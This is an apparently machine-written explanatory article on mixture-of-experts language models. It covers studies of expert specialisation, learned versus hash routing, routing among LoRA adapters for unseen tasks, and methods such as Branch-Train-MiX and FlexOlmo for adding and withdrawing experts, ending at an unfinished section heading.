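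Studies of two open models reached different conclusions about whether experts specialise by subject. In 2024 the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model, which had eight experts per layer, and found no clear pattern by subject but some by syntax. For example, the indentation in computer code often went to the same experts. The developers of OLMoE, a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, found much stronger specialisation in certain kinds of text, including scientific papers and code. Smaller experts may specialise more easily, though the two models also differ in their training.

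#### A standing committee

Wang and colleagues studied groups of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the questions of a multiple-choice exam into nine domains, such as mathematics, law and biology, and averaged the router's weights within each domain. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain and received between 30 and 70 per cent of the total weight. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 per cent, even though the model already had two shared experts meant to handle the common work.

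The committee may result partly from how the test was done. The researchers recorded the router's choice at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice exam, that token is likely to be part of the same answer prompt whatever the subject, so similar routing is unsurprising. The committee also changed with the number of experts in use. When OLMoE used six experts per token instead of eight, only 39 per cent of the original members remained.

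To test whether the committee mattered, the researchers switched it off in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the model left over a third of questions unanswered. But they didn't switch off equally large groups of other experts for comparison.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a test with that control, on a model that uses 8 of 128 experts. The researchers named each group's supposed function before the test, then compared disabling the group with disabling the same number of random experts. The most heavily used core was redundant, and groups that seemed to specialise in a subject were entangled with one another. The two studies used different models, so the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite might still be essential, but heavy use alone doesn't show that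 an expert is important.

#### Specialisation below the level of the expert

An expert can look like a generalist because it contains several specialised parts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied neurons, the individual units inside experts, in six models. For each neuron and token, they multiplied together the neuron's activity, the router's weight for its expert, and the strength of the neuron's effect on the output. They then combined these values over all the text from a domain.

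The researchers selected the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random selections would share about 6 per cent. The specialised neurons were spread unevenly across experts that also served other domains. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of experts held an unusually large share of a domain's specialised neurons, and the routers sent those experts more text from that domain.

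So a router can send mathematics to certain experts more often even though none of them handles only mathematics. Zhou and colleagues' results also give another reason to doubt the committee test. Multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject shared only 35 per cent of their important neurons, compared with over 60 per cent for two samples in the same format. A test made entirely of multiple-choice questions will therefore make different subjects look more alike.

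Experts also appear more specialised when the categories are finer. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes a tool that breaks a layer's output into features and traces each one to the experts that produced it. In three layers of Qwen3-30B, one or two experts produced most of each feature, and experts specialised in subfields much narrower than "mathematics" or "law".

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for all these patterns. Tokens with similar lists of numbers get similar router scores, so they go to similar experts. A layer's experts will therefore appear to specialise in grammar if its lists mainly record grammar, or by subject if they record subject matter. The experts then follow distinctions that the rest of the network has already made, which falls well short of the Pathways hope that each component would learn a separate, reusable skill.

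### Better generalisation or cheaper capacity

Whether a learned router adds anything beyond storage is hard to establish, because adding experts always adds weights as well.

#### Routing without learning

One way to separate the two is to replace the router with a fixed rule. In 2021 Roller and colleagues at Facebook used a hash function to assign every word in the vocabulary to an expert, effectively at random. The word "bank" always goes to the same expert, whether it means a river bank or a financial one. Their models matched or beat Switch and another learned method. Random assignment also worked better than assigning similar words to the same expert.

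Much of the benefit at that scale therefore came from having more weights, since a random rule can't divide the work meaningfully. But learned routers have improved since 2021, and the largest models still use them. *DeepSeek-V4* uses fixed hash routing only in its first three layers, where a token's list of numbers mostly reflects the word itself. The larger model's other 58 layers use learned routers.

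#### Text and images from new sources

If routing mainly adds storage, it should help most on text that resembles the training data. Artetxe and colleagues at Facebook found this pattern in 2021. On such text, a dense model needed roughly 8 to 16 times as much training computation to match a sparse one. On text from other sources, it needed only 2 to 4 times as much.

Results on images look more favourable. In 2022 Bo Li and colleagues published GMoE, an image classifier with experts, and tested it on kinds of pictures it had not trained on. For instance, a network might train on photographs and clip art of household objects, then have to recognise the same objects in paintings. GMoE outperformed earlier methods on most of the standard tests.

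The explanation for GMoE's higher accuracy was that different experts would learn different visual features, which could then recombine. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) casts doubt on this, reporting that GMoE's six experts produced nearly the same output as one another on one of these tests. GMoE's higher accuracy on that test therefore probably didn't come from dividing the work among experts.

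#### Memory and reasoning

Adding experts seems to improve a model's memory for facts more than its reasoning. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues added experts while holding the number of active weights constant. Performance kept improving on tasks that required stored knowledge but levelled off on reasoning tasks. They also proved that a model below a certain width can't solve some problems about networks of connected points, however many experts it has, although a slightly wider dense model can. Extra experts give the model more room to store facts but don't increase the computation it can do on a single token.

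Nakamura and colleagues found a stronger effect in 2025. When they added experts beyond a certain point, reasoning scores could fall even as the models kept getting better at predicting text. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation while answering closed the gap.

The two DeepSeek-V4 models show a similar pattern. The table gives their scores before the final stages of training.

| Test | Flash, 284 billion weights | Pro, 1.6 trillion weights |
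|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric, facts from memory | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning puzzles | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 |

Pro, the larger model, nearly doubles the factual scores but gains much less on reasoning. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because Pro also uses almost four times as many weights per token, and two of the reasoning scores are already close to 90.

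Sparse models can still reason well. Kimi K3 is among the strongest open models, but Moonshot gave it more than three times as many active weights as Kimi K2, as well as more experts. The research suggests that reasoning depends more on the number of active weights, and knowledge more on the total number.

#### Changing only the router

Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) tested in *Attention-Aware Routing* how much a better router could improve a model without changing its experts. They started with a trained OLMoE model, which selects 8 of 64 experts in each of 16 layers. They froze everything except the routing, which they trained on about 220,000 examples of mathematics, code and instructions.

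An ordinary router uses only the current token's list of numbers. The new router also received the model's recent attention weights, which measure how strongly the token draws on each of the previous 40 tokens. A second small table turned these weights into expert scores, and the system learned how much to mix them with the ordinary scores. The researchers made this change in the last seven layers.

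On GSM8K, the original model solved 51.33 per cent of problems. Training the ordinary routers for longer raised this to 51.99 per cent, and the attention-aware version reached 55.36 per cent, 3.37 percentage points above that baseline. Each trained figure is an average of five runs, which typically varied by less than one point. The experts stayed fixed, so the original routers had not been making the best use of them. Training those routers longer barely helped, which suggests that they lacked information about the context.

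The improvement was fairly narrow. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, accuracy rose from 14.00 to 16.64 per cent. General knowledge, code and instruction-following scores hardly changed. A much larger Qwen model gained only 1.13 points on MATH-500, which is within the variation between runs. When Kosmopoulou and colleagues used a simpler version in all 16 layers of OLMoE, scores on a general knowledge exam fell by an average of 2.1 points. The largest losses were in subjects that depend on recalling facts, such as biology and philosophy.

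The training examples included plenty of mathematics, so the gain is on new problems of a familiar kind. The experiment didn't test whether the new router could combine the experts for a task absent from its training.

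## Routing among separately trained experts on unseen tasks

The most direct test of whether routing helps with new tasks is to train many experts separately, each on one task, and then give the model a task none of them has seen. In this zero-shot test, the input comes without labelled examples or the task label that muNet's paths depend on, so the router has to choose experts from the input alone.

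Two methods remain reference points for this test. *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Muqeeth, Liu et al., 2024) introduced PHATGOOSE, which trains a small gate for each expert. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su et al., 2024) introduced Arrow, which calculates a signature for each expert from its weights.

### Experts made of small add-on weights

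The experts in both methods are low-rank adapters, usually called LoRAs. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. LoRA freezes W and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, so that the output becomes

Wx + BAx,

apart from a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 4, A reduces x to just four numbers and B turns those four into a correction to the output. Together they hold 32,768 numbers, or 0.2 per cent as many as W. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method can cut the number of weights to train by a factor of 10,000.

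Adapters take little compute to train and are easy to share. By early 2024, people had uploaded over 17,000 of them to the website Hugging Face using one popular programming library. Each adapter has two tables of numbers at many places in the model, so a router can use one adapter's tables at one place and another adapter's at the next.

### PHATGOOSE: a gate for each expert

PHATGOOSE assumes that many people each train an adapter for the same base model and share the weights but not the data.

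1. A contributor trains an adapter on one task and freezes it.
2. The contributor adds a gate v to each pair of tables. The output becomes Wx + BAx × σ(v·x), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate starts at zero, which lets half of the adapter's correction through.
3. The contributor trains only the gates, for 100 steps on the same data. A gate learns to open for tokens where the adapter's correction reduces the error.
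4. When a new input arrives, the router compares each token's list of numbers with the gates of all the experts. It first rescales every list to have an average of zero and the same spread.
5. The two experts with the most similar gates run, and softmax sets their weights.

Small differences in similarity strongly affect the weights. If the lists have 2,048 entries and a token's correlations with the two best gates are 0.10 and 0.06, the weights are 0.86 and 0.14.

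Each expert's gate is trained separately, so the gates' scores may not be comparable. Muqeeth and colleagues found that training each gate together with its adapter lowered a smaller model's average score by 5.6 points. They also found that replacing each gate with the average vector from its expert's training data lowered the main model's score on one set of tests from 56.9 to 50.2.

PHATGOOSE can't use most adapters that people have already shared, because the owner of the data has to train the gates. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (2024) lists it among the methods that need custom expert training.

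### Arrow: a signature from the weights

Arrow needs neither the data nor any further training. For each adapter, it uses a standard calculation called singular value decomposition to find the direction of the input vectors that the adapter changes most. This direction serves as the expert's signature.

Suppose a rank-1 adapter has A = (3, 4), so it responds to 3x₁ + 4x₂. Scaling A to length 1 gives its signature, (0.6, 0.8). A second adapter has the signature (0.8, −0.6), and a token arrives as (1, 2). The token's dot products with the signatures are 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Arrow ignores the sign, because negating the token's values reverses an adapter's correction without changing its size. Softmax turns the resulting scores of 2.2 and 0.4 into weights of 0.86 and 0.14. In a real model, Arrow repeats this for every token at every layer with adapters, and Ostapenko and colleagues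 blended the four highest-scoring experts.

Arrow relies on each adapter changing inputs from its own task more than other inputs. Ostapenko and colleagues checked this on 5,000 examples and found that the matching expert tended to produce a larger correction than a random one. On the tasks the experts had trained on, Arrow did almost as well as always using the matching expert. This is good evidence that Arrow can match a familiar task to its expert, but an unseen task has no matching expert.

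### Scores on unseen tasks

Muqeeth and colleagues trained one set of 36 experts and another of 166, using a version of Google's T5 model with 3 billion weights. The first tests used 11 data sets that none of the 36 experts had trained on, with tasks such as choosing the right ending for a story. The other tests came from BIG-bench, a varied collection of problems that many researchers contributed.

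The multi-task model in the table was trained on the data of all 36 experts at once. Retrieval compares the whole question with stored training examples and uses the expert whose example is closest. The methods in the last two rows aren't zero-shot, since they use the test results to choose the expert.

| Method | 11 data sets, 36 experts | BIG-bench Hard, 36 experts | BIG-bench Lite, 36 experts | BIG-bench Hard, 166 experts | BIG-bench Lite, 166 experts |
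|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHATGOOSE | 56.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Arrow | 55.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| Retrieval | 50.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Average of all experts | 45.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Multi-task model | 51.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Best single expert overall | 52.8 | 32.3 | 39.9 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| Best expert for each data set | 57.2 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

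PHATGOOSE beat joint training by 5.3 points on the 11 data sets, tied with it on BIG-bench Hard and led slightly on BIG-bench Lite. It scored 91.1 against joint training's 74.8 on a test of cause and effect, but 53.8 against 64.9 on a test of what pronouns refer to.

The multi-task model was not a very strong baseline on the 11 data sets, since using one well-chosen expert for all of them also beat it. Muqeeth and colleagues lacked the resources to train their own multi-task model, so they used a public one whose training settings may have differed. They had no fair multi-task comparison for the 166 experts.

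Going from 36 to 166 experts made better choices available, as the last row shows, but the routers mostly did not select them. On BIG-bench Lite, every zero-shot method got worse, and Arrow fell well below a plain average of all the experts. The T5 model was also too weak for some of these problems. With 36 experts, every method scored exactly 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task about following directions.

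Ostapenko and colleagues tested Arrow on two newer models, Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.8 billion weights) and Mistral's model (7 billion). They trained 256 experts on up to 10,000 examples each. One group of unseen tasks covered common sense, reasoning and programming, and the other consisted of 12 instruction-following tasks scored by overlap with the correct answers.

They also built smaller libraries by training a preliminary adapter for each task, sorting the tasks into ten groups by the similarity of their adapter weights, and training one expert per group. Training each expert requires pooling the data from the tasks in its group.

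| Method | Phi-2, 10 tasks | Mistral, 10 tasks | Phi-2, 12 instruction tasks | Mistral, 12 instruction tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 59.5 | 22.2 | 26.4 |
| One adapter trained on all tasks | 65.5 | 63.1 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 256 experts, averaged | 64.8 | 61.9 | 36.6 | 36.4 |
| 256 experts, Arrow | 66.6 | 64.4 | 37.4 | 46.9 |
| 10 group experts, averaged | 67.1 | 64.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
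| 10 group experts, Arrow | 67.4 | 63.9 | 36.7 | 45.9 |

With 256 experts, Arrow beat the jointly trained adapter in three of the four columns, by 1.1 to 1.3 points, and lost by 1.9 points in the fourth. The jointly trained adapter was only as large as a single expert, which could have limited its performance. But training all of Phi-2's weights on the pooled data gave 65.6 on the ten tasks, hardly better than the jointly trained adapter.

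Separately trained experts can therefore match joint training on new tasks, even though no one holds all the data. This is a success for modular training, but the evidence that routing generalises better than joint training is weaker, because its leads are mostly small and an average of the ten group experts usually did better still.

### Blending when no single expert fits

PHATGOOSE can combine experts within a single question, whereas a router that uses only one expert per question can never beat the best single expert for that question. For example, to judge whether a conclusion follows from a paragraph, the model might use an adapter trained on paraphrases while it processes the input and one trained on yes-or-no questions while it generates the answer.

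Some evidence suggests that PHATGOOSE benefits from using experts other than the single best one. On a small data set about what a speaker is committed to, it scored 71.7 while almost never using the best single expert, which scored 59.9. On the story endings data set, it often used the best expert when processing the input but a wide mixture when generating the output. Across all the data sets, its performance was almost unrelated to how closely its choices matched the best-expert rule.

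However, these results don't separate the effect of choosing experts for each token from the effect of using more than one expert. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, tested a router that makes one choice for the whole question instead of one for each token. On unseen tasks, blending three experts reached 88.4 per cent of the score of an adapter trained on the task itself, while using one expert reached 81.8 per cent.

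*Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) compares routing by question and routing by token more directly, using a trained router on questions from subjects the experts cover. Choosing one expert per question gave average scores of 72.8 and 79.9 for two sizes of model, and choosing an expert for each token gave 72.1 and 79.8. Routing by token seems to add little on ordinary questions, though it may still help when one question needs several skills.

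### Why averaging is hard to beat

Averaging works unusually well with adapters because their corrections are linear. For N experts, the average correction is

(1/N) Σ BᵢAᵢx.

Engineers can add this average to W once, after which the model runs as fast as it did before and needs no router.

Averaging keeps what the experts have in common and dilutes the rest. Suppose each of 36 corrections has a shared part of size 1 and a task-specific part, also of size 1, that is unrelated to the other tasks' parts. The shared part still has size 1 after averaging, but the task-specific parts mostly cancel and shrink to about 1/6. The shared part might be the ability to read an instruction and give a short answer, which is useful for nearly any new task. If a new task needs a skill that only one expert has, averaging leaves 1/36 of it.

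This explanation fits the results fairly well. Averaging did poorly on the 11 data sets, where the right individual expert helped a lot, and better on BIG-bench Hard, where the zero-shot routers had trouble selecting suitable experts. Averaging also did better with ten group experts than with 256 individual ones, since each skill is then diluted by a factor of ten instead of 256. Even when Ostapenko and colleagues assigned tasks to the ten groups at random, the average scored 66.4 on Phi-2's ten tasks, almost as high as Arrow with 256 experts. With a library of 100 experts for a third model, StableLM, averaging scored 54.5 and Arrow scored 54.6.

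The result also depends on whether each adapter's A and B are multiplied before averaging. Suppose one adapter has A = 1 and B = 1, and another has A = −1 and B = −1. Both multiply their input by 1, so their average should too. But averaging the A's and B's separately gives 0 × 0, so the averaged adapter makes no correction at all. In Muqeeth and colleagues' test on BIG-bench Hard with 36 experts, averaging A and B separately scored 31.9, while averaging their products scored 35.3. Ostapenko and colleagues combined A and B separately, so their results may understate how well averaging can work, and their Arrow scores may be too low for the same reason.

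*GenKnowSub* (2025) tries to make the experts more distinct before routing. It trains an adapter on Wikipedia text to represent general knowledge, subtracts it from each task adapter, and then uses Arrow to choose among the resulting adapters.

### Learning only the routing

Ostapenko and colleagues tested whether labelled examples could solve the routing problem on Phi-2's 12 instruction tasks. They froze the ten group experts and used the examples to learn how much of each to use at each layer. This is close to the approach envisioned in the Pathways proposal, where a model would learn a new task by choosing among existing parts.

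| Share of training data used | Only the routing learns | The routing and the experts learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, about 40 examples per task | 44.8 | 50.2 |
| 10% | 45.2 | 68.8 |
| 100% | 45.3 | 78.9 |

A plain average of the same experts scored 44.4 without any examples, so learning the best blend added less than one point, however much data the researchers used. The ten experts lacked what the new tasks needed, and more examples couldn't make up for the missing modules, as Li and Oymak's theory predicts. Even a perfect fixed blend would probably not have helped much.

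### Comparisons since 2024

*Glider* (2024), the closest successor to PHATGOOSE, supplements a per-token router with one that uses the whole instruction. It scored within one point of PHATGOOSE on all five tests in Muqeeth and colleagues' table.

Arrow is still a common baseline, but it no longer performs best. *JevSoup* (2026) uses it with 14 experts on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and *Parametric Memory Decoding for Zero-Shot Routing in LoRA-Based External Parametric Memory* (2026) also compares a new router with it. In Dhasade and colleagues' test with 48 adapters on Llama 2, Arrow reached 82.0 per cent of the task-specific adapter's score on unseen tasks with the 7-billion-weight model and 83.2 per cent with the 13-billion-weight model. Their own router, LORAUTER, reached 88.4 and 86.8 per cent.

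LORAUTER uses up to 200 labelled examples from each known task to find the best adapter for that task. When a question arrives, it finds the three known tasks whose examples are most similar to it and blends their adapters. Giving the three adapters equal weight worked about as well as weighting them by similarity (89.9 per cent for the smaller model and 86.3 per cent for the larger), so most of the benefit came from choosing good adapters to blend.

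Many of the "unseen" tasks in this test were similar to tasks the library already covered, because the researchers removed only the adapter for the task being tested. One task asks whether a sentence follows from another, and the library still held an adapter for the same task with text from different sources. LORAUTER scored 94 per cent on it, slightly better than the task's own adapter. On a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the most similar remaining task was an older version in which every question has one, and the score fell from 62 per cent to 14 per cent. Each task had only 50 test questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the two results is too large to be chance.

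The experiment also left out PHATGOOSE and a plain average of all 48 adapters. It didn't include a jointly trained model either, so it can't show whether routing still beats joint training.

Public adapters are a harder test than a library researchers trained for the purpose. LORAUTER did well with 1,567 adapters from Hugging Face, reaching 85.7 per cent on unseen tasks. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. They collected 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 and tried to improve the model on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples of each. They used the examples to set a fixed blend of adapters, so this was not zero-shot routing.

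The blends beat the original model but were hardly better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. When the new adapter was part of the blend, choosing the others at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. Adapters filled with random numbers also did about as well, so the small gains probably didn't come from anything the public adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues did find transfer when they built a library of adapters closely related to the test tasks. Muqeeth and Raffel's group had shown in 2024 that such a library can help, and this later work from the same group suggests that much of the success came from the choice of library.

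### When one question needs two experts

Unlike these tests, the one that Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built in *Position* shows whether two experts can solve a problem that requires both. They trained one adapter on who is married to whom (for example, Zint's spouse is Frosk) and another on where people live (Frosk lives in Narik). They then asked the model where Zint's spouse lives.

With only these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10 per cent for both Arrow and averaging, in models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues explain this theoretically using a simplified one-layer model. Each adapter changes the output for questions like those it trained on, and the combined question partly resembles both kinds. Adding the two changes moves the output towards a mixture of Frosk and Narik, but the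 model needed to use the first answer to look up the second.

The researchers gave both adapters extra training in combining facts, using two-step questions about other, invented people with the reasoning written out. In tests with real names and made-up facts, this raised accuracy from 1–9 per cent to 74–95 per cent, depending on the model. Accuracy stayed below 12 per cent when the extra training left out the written reasoning. Giving the extra training to only one adapter also worked much less well.

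If Dean's separate teams built modules this way, each team would probably also have to train its module to work with others. But that training does not have to include the exact combination being tested. When the training used other pairs of relations, such as a person's parent and home, accuracy was still between 43 and 92 per cent.

Routing can also damage the base model's existing skills. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on school mathematics problems and another on the same problems with one extra condition, then tested problems with two extra conditions. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics solved 68 per cent of these by itself, 34 per cent with the average of the two adapters and 27 per cent with Arrow. The adapters had learned to solve problems in prose, whereas the model normally used code, which explains part of the drop. But when the researchers retrained the adapters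 on solutions with code and used a matching prompt, the best combination still solved only 40 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the model alone.

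## Adding and removing experts in a language model

An adapter holds far less than a full expert, and Dean's idea of a model built by a hundred teams requires modules large enough to hold a whole subject. Copying such a module's weights into a model is simple, but getting the router to use it well is hard, because the router has only learned to choose among the experts it trained with.

### Why a ninth expert causes trouble

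A router for eight experts has a table with eight rows, and each expert's score is the dot product of its row and the token's vector. A ninth expert needs a ninth row, which the earlier training doesn't provide. If the row is all zeros, the new expert scores 0 on every token. If the model runs the two highest-scoring experts per token and the second-best score is usually about 1, the new expert rarely runs, so it learns little. If the row is filled with random numbers, the expert runs on arbitrary tokens.

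Training the new ninth row on text from the new subject can make the model worse at the old subjects. Suppose each token's list has only two entries and the model runs one expert per token. A typical token from an old subject is (1, 0), and expert 1, whose row is (1, 0), handles it. A typical token from the new subject is (0.6, 0.8). Training pushes the ninth row in that direction, say to (1.2, 1.6).

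| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 9 after training | Expert 1 if its row also changes to (0.7, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old subject, (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| New subject, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The router now sends both tokens to expert 9, although expert 9 has learned nothing about the old subject. Freezing the first eight rows doesn't prevent this. Training those rows too makes the problem worse, because lowering expert 1's score on the new tokens also lowers its score on the old ones. The training error doesn't reveal the problem, since the new text contains no old tokens. muNet could protect old tasks by freezing their paths because a task label selected the path, but a language model's router selects an expert from the token alone.

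### Branch-Train-MiX: training the router last

One solution is to train the experts first, then a new router on data from every subject. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta did this in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) with Llama-2 7B, a dense model with 7 billion weights.

1. They made three copies of the model and kept the original as a generalist.
2. They trained each copy separately, on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, 210 billion of computer code and 42 billion of Wikipedia text. The three runs never had to communicate, so a failure in one didn't stop the others.
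3. They merged the four models. In each layer, the four blocks that process tokens separately became four experts. For the attention layers and everything else, the researchers averaged the models' weights.
4. They gave each layer a new router and trained the merged model on another 80 billion tokens from all the sources, including the kind of text Llama-2 had originally learned from. The router picked two experts per token, and a penalty encouraged it to use all four.

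The merged model has about 20 billion weights and uses 11 billion on each token.

The table compares it with three baselines that used the same domain data. The dense baseline is a single copy of Llama-2. Sparse upcycling builds a mixture of experts that starts with four identical copies of each block. Branch-Train-Merge skips the final 80 billion tokens of joint training. It keeps the four trained models separate and blends the predictions of the two whose training data most resemble the input.

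| Model | Maths | Code | Factual knowledge | Common-sense reasoning | MMLU, an exam in many subjects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 40.7 |
| Dense baseline | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| Identical experts at the start | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 46.3 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
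| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

The separate copies lost a good deal of their earlier ability before the merger. The mathematics copy improved from 14.7 to 39.5 on school mathematics problems but fell from 58.5 to 37.1 on trivia questions. The merged model kept most of the gains in mathematics and code without losing the older skills. The final training on general text probably helped, because the dense baseline also received it and kept those skills.

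Training the experts separately mainly saved time. The mixture with identical experts averaged 47.3, only 0.6 points behind Branch-Train-MiX, when it received roughly the same computing time and the final mixture of data throughout. Branch-Train-MiX used slightly less computing time, 926 GPU-days against 1,007 (a GPU-day is one day of work by one chip), and processed 533 billion tokens instead of 252 billion.

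#### What the new router learned

The router's choices only partly matched the experts' subjects. Without the balancing penalty, it relied heavily on the mathematics expert and almost never used the code expert. Adding the penalty made the code expert the most used for both code and mathematics. The router sent school mathematics problems mostly to the code expert and the generalist, and used the mathematics expert more for a harder set of problems.

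In a shorter test with 10 billion tokens of joint training, removing the penalty raised the school mathematics score from 29.8 to 34.6 and lowered the score on one coding test from 27.4 to 19.5. The average over five tests barely changed. It stayed the same when the researchers also froze the experts, so this stage seems to have mainly trained the router and the averaged weights, since the experts had already learned their subjects.

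Training the router may matter less than expected. *Flexible and Effective Mixing of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that merged models often did well without router training, although a small amount of targeted training helped with mathematics.

Branch-Train-MiX only partly allows independent development. Different teams could train the copies, but whoever runs the joint stage needs all their data. Adding a fifth expert would mean repeating that stage. Sukhbaatar and colleagues don't report removing an expert. Doing so would leave some of what the model had learned from that expert's data, because the averaged attention layers come partly from the same copy.

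### FlexOlmo: learning beside a frozen partner

Hospitals, publishers and companies often have useful text that they can't hand over. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, presents a method that lets each data owner train an expert without sharing the data.

1. The institute trains a dense public model, with 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens of web text.
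2. Each owner places a second expert beside the public one in every layer. It starts as an identical copy. The owner trains this copy and its router row on 50 billion tokens of private text, while the public expert, its row and the attention layers stay frozen.
3. The owner's row doesn't start from random numbers. An existing model summarises each of a sample of the owner's documents as a list of numbers, and the average of those lists becomes the starting row.
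4. To merge the experts, engineers put them side by side and stack their rows into one table. This needs no further training.
5. If the owners agree, engineers can then tune the router on 5 billion tokens of public text. Part of this text consists of public documents that a classifier has picked out because they resemble each owner's data.

All the owners train their experts alongside the same frozen public expert. Each new expert learns to work with the public one, which is meant to make the new experts work with one another too.

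An owner's training compares the new expert only with the public one, so the scores of two private experts may not be comparable. The researchers therefore add a negative number b_i to each private expert's score and prefer expert i to the public expert only if

r_i · x + b_i > r_pub · x,

where r_i and r_pub are the two experts' rows. Suppose a mathematics token scores 1.0 for the public expert, 1.5 for the mathematics expert and 1.1 for the news expert. If b is −0.3 for both private experts, their scores fall to 1.2 and 0.8. The mathematics expert still beats the public one, but the news expert's small and probably accidental lead disappears.

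#### Results with seven data owners

Shi and colleagues simulated seven owners with separate collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The merged model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them on each token, because it runs only four of its eight experts. Running more than four didn't improve its MMLU score.

The second row of the table shows the best result in each column from any of the seven private experts, each tested on its own. Branch-Train-Merge again blends the predictions of two separate models. The average covers 11 groups of tests, including several not shown.

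| Model | Maths | Code | News writing | Poetry | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 55.9 | 42.4 |
| Best private expert for each column | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 56.5 | – |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 54.4 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, tuned router | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 52.4 |

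The merged model gained most of the private experts' skill in mathematics and code. It also kept the public model's older abilities, whereas the private experts did badly outside their own subjects. The news expert scored only 36.4 on MMLU. Tuning the router raised the overall score by about one point but slightly lowered the scores in mathematics and code.

A smaller test with the public expert and three private ones measured the effects of the method's parts separately. The public model averaged 36.9, and FlexOlmo without router tuning averaged 46.7. Removing the frozen partner eliminated most of this gain, lowering the average to 38.8. Leaving out the negative numbers lowered the average by only 0.9 points. Starting the rows at random as well lowered it by another 1.4, because the private experts then ended up with very similar rows.

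The same test compared FlexOlmo with an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, enough to cover only half the data, the ordinary mixture scored 46.3, against 47.8 for FlexOlmo with a tuned router. With twice the computation and all the data, it scored 51.5. Keeping the data separate therefore lowers performance when computation is plentiful.

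Branch-Train-MiX scored only 40.0 here, but it was at a severe disadvantage because the researchers trained its merged model on public text alone. Pooling private data would have broken the rules of the test.

In another test, FlexOlmo started from a stronger public model and added only a mathematics expert and a code expert. Its average score was 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, a dense model given the same amount of training from the same starting point. However, FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer each question, so the comparison is less even.

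#### Withdrawing an expert

An owner can withdraw by having the expert and its row in the router deleted. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at news writing, and its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Because the shared weights were frozen during each owner's training, the news collection directly affected only the deleted weights. Tuning the router weakens this guarantee slightly, because it adjusts all the rows together, partly on public documents chosen for their resemblance to the private ones.

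Sharing weights also reveals a little of the training data. Shi and colleagues gave the models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether the models could reproduce what came next. They recovered 1.6 per cent of the documents from the mathematics expert alone, 0.7 per cent from the merged model, and 0.1 per cent from a model that had never trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method that formally limits such leaks.

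FlexOlmo comes close to what Dean described, since the owners can work at different times and never exchange data. But they all depend on the same frozen model. If the institute improved that model's attention layers, the existing experts would still be trained for the old ones.

### EMO: modules without subject labels

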